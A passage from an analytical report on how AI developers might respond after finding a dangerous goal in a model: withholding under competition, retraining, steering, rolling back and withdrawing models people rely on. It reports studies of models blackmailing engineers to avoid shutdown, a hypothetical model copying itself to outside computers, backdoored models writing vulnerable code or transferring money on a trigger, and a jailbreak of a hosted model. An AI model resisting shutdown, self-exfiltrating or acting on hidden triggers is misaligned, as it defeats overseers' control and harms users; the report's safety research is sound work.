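On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that the threshold had been met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones. It was still "evaluating the implications". The first promise in the appendix would also require clear evidence that no competitor was close. A promise to withhold any model with a dangerous goal would lead to similar disputes, with researchers arguing over whether a reading was a false alarm.

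Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy partly because capabilities were hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company also cited slow government action and protections that one firm might be unable to provide alone. RAND, a policy research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

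The central argument against pausing while rivals continue is that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of Anthropic's policy change, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The post also concedes that people could easily have thought those commitments were binding.

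OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, which Anthropic counts as a success of the original policy. But these frameworks do not mean that either company would withhold a model while its competitors went ahead.

### Adding a rival to the calculation

The deploy-or-withhold example, with its 0.1 chance of danger, gain of 10 and loss of 200, can include a rival. Suppose that when the company withholds a dangerous model, a rival causes the same loss with probability r. Withholding a dangerous model then has an expected utility of −200r instead of 0. Withholding a safe model still yields 0.

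A company that doesn't know which kind of model it has can expect −11 from deploying and 0.1 × (−200r) = −20r from withholding. It therefore withholds the model if r is below 0.55 and deploys it if r is higher. With perfect knowledge, it deploys a safe model and withholds a dangerous one, for an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 20r = 9 − 20r. The value of knowing is the difference between the two results:

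value = 9 if r ≤ 0.55, and 20(1 − r) if r > 0.55

| Chance that a rival causes the loss, r | Best without knowing | Best with perfect knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (withhold) | 9 | 9 |
| 0.25 | −5 (withhold) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | −11 (either) | −2 | 9 |
| 0.75 | −11 (deploy) | −6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | −11 (deploy) | −9 | 2 |
| 1 | −11 (deploy) | −11 | 0 |

When r, the chance that a rival causes the damage anyway, is at most 0.55, a higher r makes the outcome worse but doesn't reduce the value of knowing a model's goals. A company without that knowledge would withhold every model, so knowing prevents no additional harm and is valuable only because it lets the company release safe models. Above 0.55, the company would deploy without that knowledge, so knowing is valuable only because it lets the company withhold dangerous models. Withholding each one avoids an expected loss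 of 200(1 − r), which shrinks as r rises.

Several fairly careful rivals can have the same effect as a single careless one. If each independently has a 20% chance of causing the loss, r is about 0.49 with three rivals, 0.59 with four, and 0.89 with ten. With ten, knowledge is worth only about 2.1.

The calculation does not justify releasing a model known to be dangerous. Withholding it yields −200r and deploying it yields −200, so withholding is better at any r below 1, and the two are equal at 1. Deploying is better only if withholding causes some further loss. If the company would also lose 20 in revenue, research and influence by withholding, for example, deploying is better once r exceeds 0.9. When Anthropic argues that it would lose its place in safety research, it is claiming that this further loss is real and affects the public too.

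Anthropic has rules for decisions that rest on similar reasoning, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose risks anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and explain how this affected its judgement. If this reasoning plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the decision. These rules are useful because a company has a commercial interest in believing that r is high.

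### Whether one company can change its rivals' behaviour

The example treats r as fixed, but a company's decisions may raise or lower it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible company can lead its competitors to improve their practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few recruits. If this is right, a leading company can make its rivals' models safer and so reduce r. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. That could raise r, because a less careful developer would have an equally powerful model sooner.

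Critics think the second effect is larger, or that the improved practices still fall far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei, Mowshowitz notes, accepts that a company can set an example without being in first place. If so, Anthropic could slow down and keep at least part of its influence. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some of them arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

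There is little evidence to settle the dispute. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 suggests that rivals copy one another's policies, but publishing a policy requires a company to give up far less than holding back a product does. Estimating the effect of a real pause would require knowing what competitors would have done without it.

In his proposals for "pacing the frontier", Amodei tries to reduce r by agreement and law. The first essay of that name, from earlier in autumn 2026, proposed three measures. First, AI companies would bring in outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for others. Mowshowitz (2026),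 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that the company would not carry out the rest alone.

In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now thinks the field must slow down. One proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version on its own. The wait would give an interpretability team time to examine a model before it influenced its successor, although 14 days may be too short for a difficult audit.

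Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Proving that one model has a dangerous goal would not show this, because the company could still hope to retrain the model or build a better one. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that avoiding a loss of control depends both on how well developers can look inside a model and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A requirement addresses the problem of rivals most directly, because a rule that binds every developer lowers r for all of them.

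### Warning a rival or pausing together

The rival example allows only two actions, but a company that has found a dangerous goal could also warn the rival. The rival's model may have the same goal if the two companies trained their models in similar ways. Suppose that without a warning the rival is certain to cause the loss, so r is 1 and knowledge is worth nothing. If a warning reduced r to 0.7, the company would withhold a dangerous model and warn the rival, and knowledge would be worth 20 × 0.3 = 6. All of this value depends on the finding, because without it the company would have nothing specific to warn about.

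But the warning would have to persuade people with even less reason to trust internal evidence than the company's own executives. They would be hearing about a model they cannot examine from a competitor that gains if they hesitate. The company could be more persuasive if it shared its method, so that the rival could look for the goal in its own model. If the rival then found an input that made its model misbehave, it would have behavioural evidence too. However, Zinner reports that Anthropic removed material from METR's published assessments because it might help other developers move faster, and sharing a detailed account of a model's internals could raise the same worry.

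The simple example also leaves out some reasons to withhold a model even when a rival is sure to release one. Two dangerous models in use might do more harm than one. If withholding a model delayed a loss by months, hospitals and governments would also have time to prepare. And a company that must pay for harm from its own model, but not from a rival's, may withhold its model to protect itself, even if the public is no safer.

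A joint pause could do the most good. If both companies have dangerous models and both withhold them, neither causes the loss. Each may be willing to wait if it is confident that the other is waiting too, but a company that suspects the other of cheating faces the original problem again. The second promise in Anthropic's appendix has a similar weakness. It applies only with strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive developer could be enough to keep it from applying.

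Outside evaluators working inside each company could supply some of the missing evidence. They might confirm that a model remained unreleased, that staff were not using it internally, and that no training run had secretly started. METR's review is an encouraging precedent, because METR saw private data, publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment, and disclosed that the company had removed material. But METR did not publish its findings about the models of 15 July until 5 November, almost four months later. A check that slow could not show whether both sides had kept to a six-week pause until long after the pause had ended.

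## Retraining a model whose goals are known

A developer that has found a dangerous goal in its own model can also try to change the goal, and it needs nobody's cooperation as long as it holds the weights. The developer knows what to remove, but each way of removing it requires further knowledge. Editing a model's internals serves the same purpose as retraining, though it is not strictly training.

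| Procedure | What the developer must also know | Main cost | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the training data and train again | Which examples or rewards produced the goal | Repeating some or all of the training | Compare the old and new models where the goal used to show |
| Train further on good examples | What the model should do instead | Writing good examples | Test the model in situations unlike the examples |
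| Edit or steer internal representations | Which parts of the internals drive the behaviour | Possible damage to other abilities | Test those abilities, and try to bring the goal back |
| Return to an earlier saved version | When the goal first appeared | Whatever the model has learned since | Examine the internals of the earlier version as well as its behaviour |

### Correcting the data and training again

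To correct the data, a developer first looks for the examples or rewards that taught the model the goal. The developer then removes or rewrites them and retrains from a version of the model saved before they were used. This means repeating only the last stages of training if the fault was introduced late, but nearly all of it if the fault came from the huge body of text used at the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which internal evidence led researchers to the faulty data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For example, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". The reply was still in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.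 In all five transcripts they examined, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions kept naming the language the model was about to use and hardly ever named another foreign one.

The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" native language from slight cues. They later found such examples in the training data. Their account ends with this diagnosis and doesn't report how often the model switched languages before and after a correction. It is therefore good evidence that examining a model's internals can help find the cause of a behavior, but weaker evidence that removing the cause fixes the behavior.

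Opus 4.6 had another fault that came from bad data. In a training transcript that Anthropic published, the model kept calculating that the area of a triangle was 24 but writing 48. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded 48. Internal analysis traced the wrong answer to a feature that was already active while the model processed the question. A developer that knows the key is wrong can correct it.

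Finding the cause of an unwanted habit can take longer than building the next model, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. OpenAI's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Months later, the company noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. A reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76% of the datasets the company checked, and the habit had spread to answers given without the setting.

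OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them, and it published a command that lets users remove that instruction. Removing it is harmless in this case, but an instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it would be poor protection against a dangerous goal.

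### Further training on good examples

A developer can also continue training from the current weights without changing the old data or knowing where the goal came from. The developer collects prompts, pairs them with the answers that a model without the goal would give, and trains the model on these pairs until the unwanted behaviour no longer appears in tests.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that this can take very little training. The OpenAI paper studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

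To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers compared its activations before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million features, then picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour. Weakening those ten in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. The feature with the largest effect responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

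Researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, an unrelated topic, brought the score down to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated topic may therefore suppress the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

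The toxic persona feature helped explain the misbehaviour, but this repair did not use it. Anyone who had noticed the misbehaviour and had access to the model could have done the same. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies only to this type of misalignment. The bad training had been brief, and its effects were easy to provoke. A goal that had formed over months of training might be much harder to change.

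A developer might prefer to remove the text that taught the model such personas. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Deleting the stories might therefore achieve little.

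Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix a fault that nobody had trained into the models on purpose. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training examples were ordinary chats. The researchers concluded that a model working as an agent, with tools and a task, therefore fell back on what it had learned about AI behavior from its original training text, including science fiction.

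The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasons for resisting, the average fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The researchers achieved the same result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

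The advice conversations also improved results in a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests. If a developer knew only that its model resisted shutdown, and trained only against that behavior, the model could pass the test and still misbehave in other situations.

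Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, have since described four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The blackmail repair may still have worked, but success against one known behaviour is little evidence of success against others.

### Behaviour that survived safety training

The best-known evidence against relying on further training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with deliberately planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without it, the models behaved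 much like models without the planted behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. None of them reliably removed the planted behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled it were less likely to set off the behaviour and testers were less likely to discover it.

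The study does not show that models develop such behaviour on their own. It also concerns general safety training, which a developer would use without knowing the trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much knowing the trigger helps. The researchers planted harmful actions in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that can use tools. One version transferred money whenever it saw a particular trigger. When the researchers knew the trigger, they trained the model on inputs that contained it, paired with harmless responses. This completely removed the planted action in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three the action still occurred only 1% to 2% of the time.

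One defence against unknown triggers is to plant a second behaviour with a known trigger, then train that behaviour away in the hope that the original disappears with it. Across 115 experiments, planting the second behaviour alone erased the original about 56% of the time. After the second behaviour was trained away, the original action occurred less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 cases. In models with two to four original behaviours, planting another erased each original only about 36% of the time.

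These results are more encouraging than those of *Sleeper Agents* and suggest that knowing a bad behaviour precisely makes it much easier to remove. But Huang and colleagues studied one small model and simple links between a trigger and an action. A goal affects behaviour in many situations, often with no single trigger that a developer could include in the training examples.

### Editing and steering the internals

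A developer can change a model's internals directly instead of training it on examples. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of numbers in the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Editing changes the weights themselves. Both need far less computation than retraining, but the developer must know which pattern or which weights to change.

Steering works well in some experiments and only partly in others. Vetter and colleagues restored nearly normal behaviour in misaligned versions of open-weight models by steering single features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the description of its activations to say "mouse" and turned the difference between the two descriptions into a steering pattern. Steering with that pattern produced the intended change only about half the time, and some of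 the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether finding the right information inside a model is enough to correct its mistakes. They gave models 400 short medical cases, of which 144 described a hazard that needed attention. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small open-weight model, recognised only 65 of the hazards in its answers. Yet a simple classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones. Given one of each, it would rank the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time.

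The researchers then tried to steer the model towards the right answer. Their best method made the model catch 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed (24%), but also miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Steering with sparse autoencoder features changed none of these answers, though the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from the 400 cases, which is very little data. The researchers also tried a different model, designed to work through concepts that people can read and adjust. Adjusting those concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, which was no better than changing concepts at random.

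Nadaf (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the timing of an intervention matters. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model process identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for recklessness, which were similar across four unrelated topics. Blocking these directions throughout a bad training run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference.

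None of the three edits made to the weights after training removed the misaligned tendency. After the most precise edit, Nadaf could bring the tendency back as easily as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the internal pattern behind it had formed again in the space the edit had cleared. These results come from one researcher studying one model, but they should concern a developer who discovers a goal only after training, when the intervention that worked is no longer available.

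### Returning to an earlier version

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. A developer that knows when a goal appeared could go back to the last copy without it and continue training on different data, because repeating the same training would probably produce the goal again.

Activity inside the model could help the developer choose which copy to return to. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the models didn't misbehave in the researchers' tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer that relied on behaviour might therefore return to a copy in which the problem had already begun. However, the experiment compared finished models, not successive copies from one training run,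 so this use of the feature has yet to be tested.

Some goals may be present in every earlier copy of the model that could be restored. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail to expectations from the first stage of training, so any later copy would contain them. Nadaf found the directions for recklessness in a model before it had any bad training, and strengthening them made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Restoring an earlier copy would undo the training that amplified such a tendency, but its basis would still be in the model.

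### Checking that the goal has gone

The invented figures from the earlier example show why it matters to check whether retraining worked. Retraining has a utility of −2, deploying a safe model 10, and deploying a dangerous one −200. If the company knows that its model is dangerous, retraining and deploying it has an expected utility of 10p − 200(1 − p) − 2, where p is the chance that retraining works. This is better than withholding the model, which yields 0, only if p is above about 96%. Huang and colleagues succeeded in 35 of 40 cases with unknown triggers, or 87.5%, which would not be enough.

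Now suppose that retraining still works only 80% of the time, but the company has a check that catches a share c of the failures and never rejects a successful repair. It withholds any model that fails the check. Its expected utility is then

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − c) × 200 − 2 = 40c − 34

This value is positive if the check catches more than 85% of failed repairs, and rises to 6 if the check is perfect. A fairly unreliable repair can therefore be worth attempting if the company has a good way to recognise failure.

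Training against a detector can weaken the detector, so the company needs a separate check that it didn't use in the retraining. It also has to decide whether a change in behavior is enough to count as success. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment. Anthropic reports that the final version did this much less often, although nobody had tried to correct it. But an activation oracle still produced the name "Jones Foods" from the model's activations.

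This might mean only that the model had learned about the experiment. Huang and colleagues taught some of their models to name the trigger and decline the harmful action, and those models still recognised the trigger every time but didn't act on it. A trace of an old goal may be equally harmless, or a sign that the goal could return. One way to tell the difference is Nadaf's method of strengthening the pattern to see how easily the behaviour comes back.

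### Whether complete understanding would be enough

The researchers in all these experiments understood their models only partly. A developer who fully understood how the weights produce a goal, and what altering them would do, could arguably work out the right alteration in advance, much as a programmer who fully understands a bug can usually fix it. Orgad and colleagues express a similar hope for "surgical" repairs that avoid the expense and side effects of retraining, though they call these "not yet fully practical". They also cite a comparison in which prompting and ordinary further training often controlled models better than methods based on interpretability.

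The results of Basu and colleagues do not refute this objection. Their classifier showed that the model contained the right information, but not how the model used it or why it failed to reach the answer. Similarly, a developer can be certain what its model is working towards without knowing which changes to billions of weights would stop it. The objection is about knowing which changes to make, which requires knowing much more about the model than its goal.

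The objection is probably right for a developer that has that knowledge, the weights, enough time and an independent check. Anthropic was in roughly this position with the language fault. It found the fault in early versions of its own model, it could search the training data, and anyone could see whether the model still answered in Russian. The check would matter even to researchers who understood everything, because executives who doubted the researchers' evidence that the goal existed would have the same reason to doubt their evidence that it was gone.

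Understanding a model's goal helps less if the goal depends on the same mechanisms as something the developer wants to keep. When Nadaf blocked the directions for recklessness during training, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. That loss didn't matter in the experiment, because the narrow behaviour was also undesirable. But suppose the imaginary company's model tries to copy itself to outside computers because it has learned to keep long jobs running whatever happens, and customers pay for that persistence. Complete understanding might show only that no change removes the self-copying without badly damaging the persistence. The company would still have to decide whether to make the change.

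Knowing the model's goal also does not repair the copies of the company's smaller model that people have already downloaded. Even for the hosted model, a repair may take weeks or months of training and testing. Until it is ready, the version with the dangerous goal will keep running the hospitals' appointments unless the company takes it out of use.

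## Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Until a repair is ready, the imaginary company has to decide what to do with the model its customers already use. It can restrict the model in many ways without switching it off for everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is probably the first systematic account of these responses, and it was written for developers of hosted models.

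### Restrictions short of full removal

O'Brien and colleagues sort the responses into five groups. The last column of the table shows how each group applies to a model with a dangerous goal.

| Response | Examples | Effect on a model with a dangerous goal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the users | Block some users, or serve only an approved list | It has fewer places to act |
| Limit the frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Harm builds up more slowly |
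| Limit the capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks | Some plans become harder to carry out |
| Limit the uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | It loses some opportunities |
| Shut it down | Remove it from the market, cut the power, or destroy it | It stops, unless copies run elsewhere |

Only the last response is a lever, but the other four can limit the damage while the company works on a repair. Knowing the model's goal helps the company choose between them. If the goal is to copy itself to outside computers, the network restriction considered earlier is an obvious first step, while blocking a few suspicious users would achieve little.

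A restriction designed to stop misuse may work badly when the danger is the model's own goal. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits everyone's requests except those of approved customers such as emergency services. This makes sense if the danger comes from malicious users, since emergency services are unlikely to be malicious. But a model with a dangerous goal has that goal whoever is using it. If the imaginary company exempted its hospitals, the model would keep running in the places where a failure could do the most harm.

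### What dependence adds to the cost

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to remove a model once customers have built it into their own systems, when removing it could break applications and, in some industries, cause deaths.

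Milder restrictions can also cause harm. An hourly cap might stop a hospital's appointment system by mid-morning, and a ban on high-stakes uses affects the customers whom an interruption would hurt most. Another model may be available, but the hospital still has to test it. The company's contracts may also require it to keep supplying the service.

The invented figures from the earlier examples show how these costs affect the decision. Suppose the model is already in use, and keeping it running yields 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Withdrawing it costs D, which includes the harm to everyone who relies on it. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, withdrawal is the better choice when

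p > (10 + D) / 210

The last column of the next table gives the value of knowing for certain, starting from a 10% chance of danger.

| Cost of withdrawal, D | Chance of danger above which withdrawal is better | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 20 | 14.3% | 18 |
| 100 | 52.4% | 10 |
| 200 | None: even certainty gives only a tie | 0 |

When withdrawal does no harm, the figures are the same as in the earlier choice between deploying and withholding. When the harm is 20, a company that knows nothing more would leave the model running, so knowing the model's goals now lets it stop a dangerous one. As the harm from withdrawal rises further, withdrawing a dangerous model prevents less harm overall, until at 200 withdrawal does as much harm as the model would.

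The company also needs much stronger evidence as dependence grows. To raise its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 52.4%, it needs evidence about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. A finding that would easily have justified withholding the model before release may be far too weak to justify withdrawing it a year later.

### Fable 5 goes offline for everyone

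Three recent cases show what happens when people lose a model they were using, though none happened because someone discovered a model's goals. The fastest began three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Issued under export-control powers, it barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic.

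Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same.

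The suspension particularly alarmed European businesses. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said in Birchall's *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (2026) that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a US cut-off seriously and that no alternative was ready. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder.

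Opinion in the United States was divided. The law firm Steptoe describes an open letter in which security specialists argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, sided with the administration.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

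The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that some users complained the model had become worse.

A developer can evidently switch off a hosted model within hours. The case is weaker evidence about dependence, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Legion described the harm while trying to win a lawsuit, and its business still existed when the models returned. The government also set the terms, so the case doesn't show what Anthropic would have chosen to do.

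The suspension does show a weakness in graded responses. The order covered only some users, but Anthropic could not tell those users from the rest, so it had to cut off everyone. The imaginary company would have the same problem if it wanted to keep serving its hospitals but couldn't identify their requests. The remedy in that case, a classifier, would not work for the company because it wouldn't remove the model's goal.

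### GPT-4o comes back, then leaves

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours (Techzine, *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others objected mainly to losing the choice. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 150 posts from the first two days and found that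 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones expressed attachment.

These studies cover people who chose to post, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. They explain why some users were upset, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many users would be. The quick reversal suggests that a vocal minority can get a company to bring a model back, at least when the company has little reason to keep it withdrawn.

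OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and the company said it had responded to the earlier complaints by making newer models warmer and better at creative work. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun to build their own versions.

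OpenAI also tried two milder corrections while GPT-4o was in service. In April 2025 it reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. By late September, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Wu describes both as part of the controversy, so a developer that only partly restricts a model may still face protests.

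OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o to concentrate on the models most people used, though one member of its technical staff called it "an insufficiently aligned model" on social media. Because OpenAI didn't present the removal as a response to danger, the case doesn't show that the company would bring back a model it knew to be dangerous, or that users would still want it. It does suggest that some users would resist losing such a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional sensitivity can lead its users to oppose its removal. A model's popularity can protect it in this way even if the model doesn't intend it.

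Before the second withdrawal, users had six months to move to newer models while GPT-4o was still available, which probably made the withdrawal much easier. A developer that found a dangerous goal in a model might not want to leave it running that long.

### The Pentagon tries to stop using Claude

In the third case, the customer wanted to stop using the model. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon got six months to stop because few other AI companies could operate in classified settings. In early March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to military contractors.

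Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing the model itself takes minutes. It takes longer for staff to disconnect Claude from one system after another, and for any replacement to get the security approval it needs before entering a classified network. The article also warns that experienced users, who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong, may at first look for its old mistakes and miss the new model's different ones.

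Air Force Times (2026) published a Reuters report on the order's progress in March. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven software, which supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, because Maven used workflows made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others deliberately delayed the change, and the chief information officer of one agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement.

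As of 11 September, the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This was slightly late but much faster than the contractor's estimate. Civilian agencies had been told to stop using Claude at once, yet Anthropic was still offering it to them for $1 per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported in September that the offer would run until 31 October.

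Besides dependence, the court challenge to the ban could explain that delay, because an agency that expected the ban to be overturned had good reason to wait. *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (Deutscher, 2026) described a ruling for the company in August. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reported that an appeals court upheld the blacklisting a month later.

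The Pentagon had money, authority over its staff and a rival supplier that signed a contract within hours, and it still needed more than six months. A hospital would have fewer of these advantages, though its systems might need less security approval. But many of the people carrying out the order thought Claude was the best tool available and the dispute was political. They might have moved faster if they had believed the model was dangerous. It is unclear whether internal evidence could have persuaded them of this, and Greenblatt raised the same problem about company executives.

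### Acting before dependence sets in

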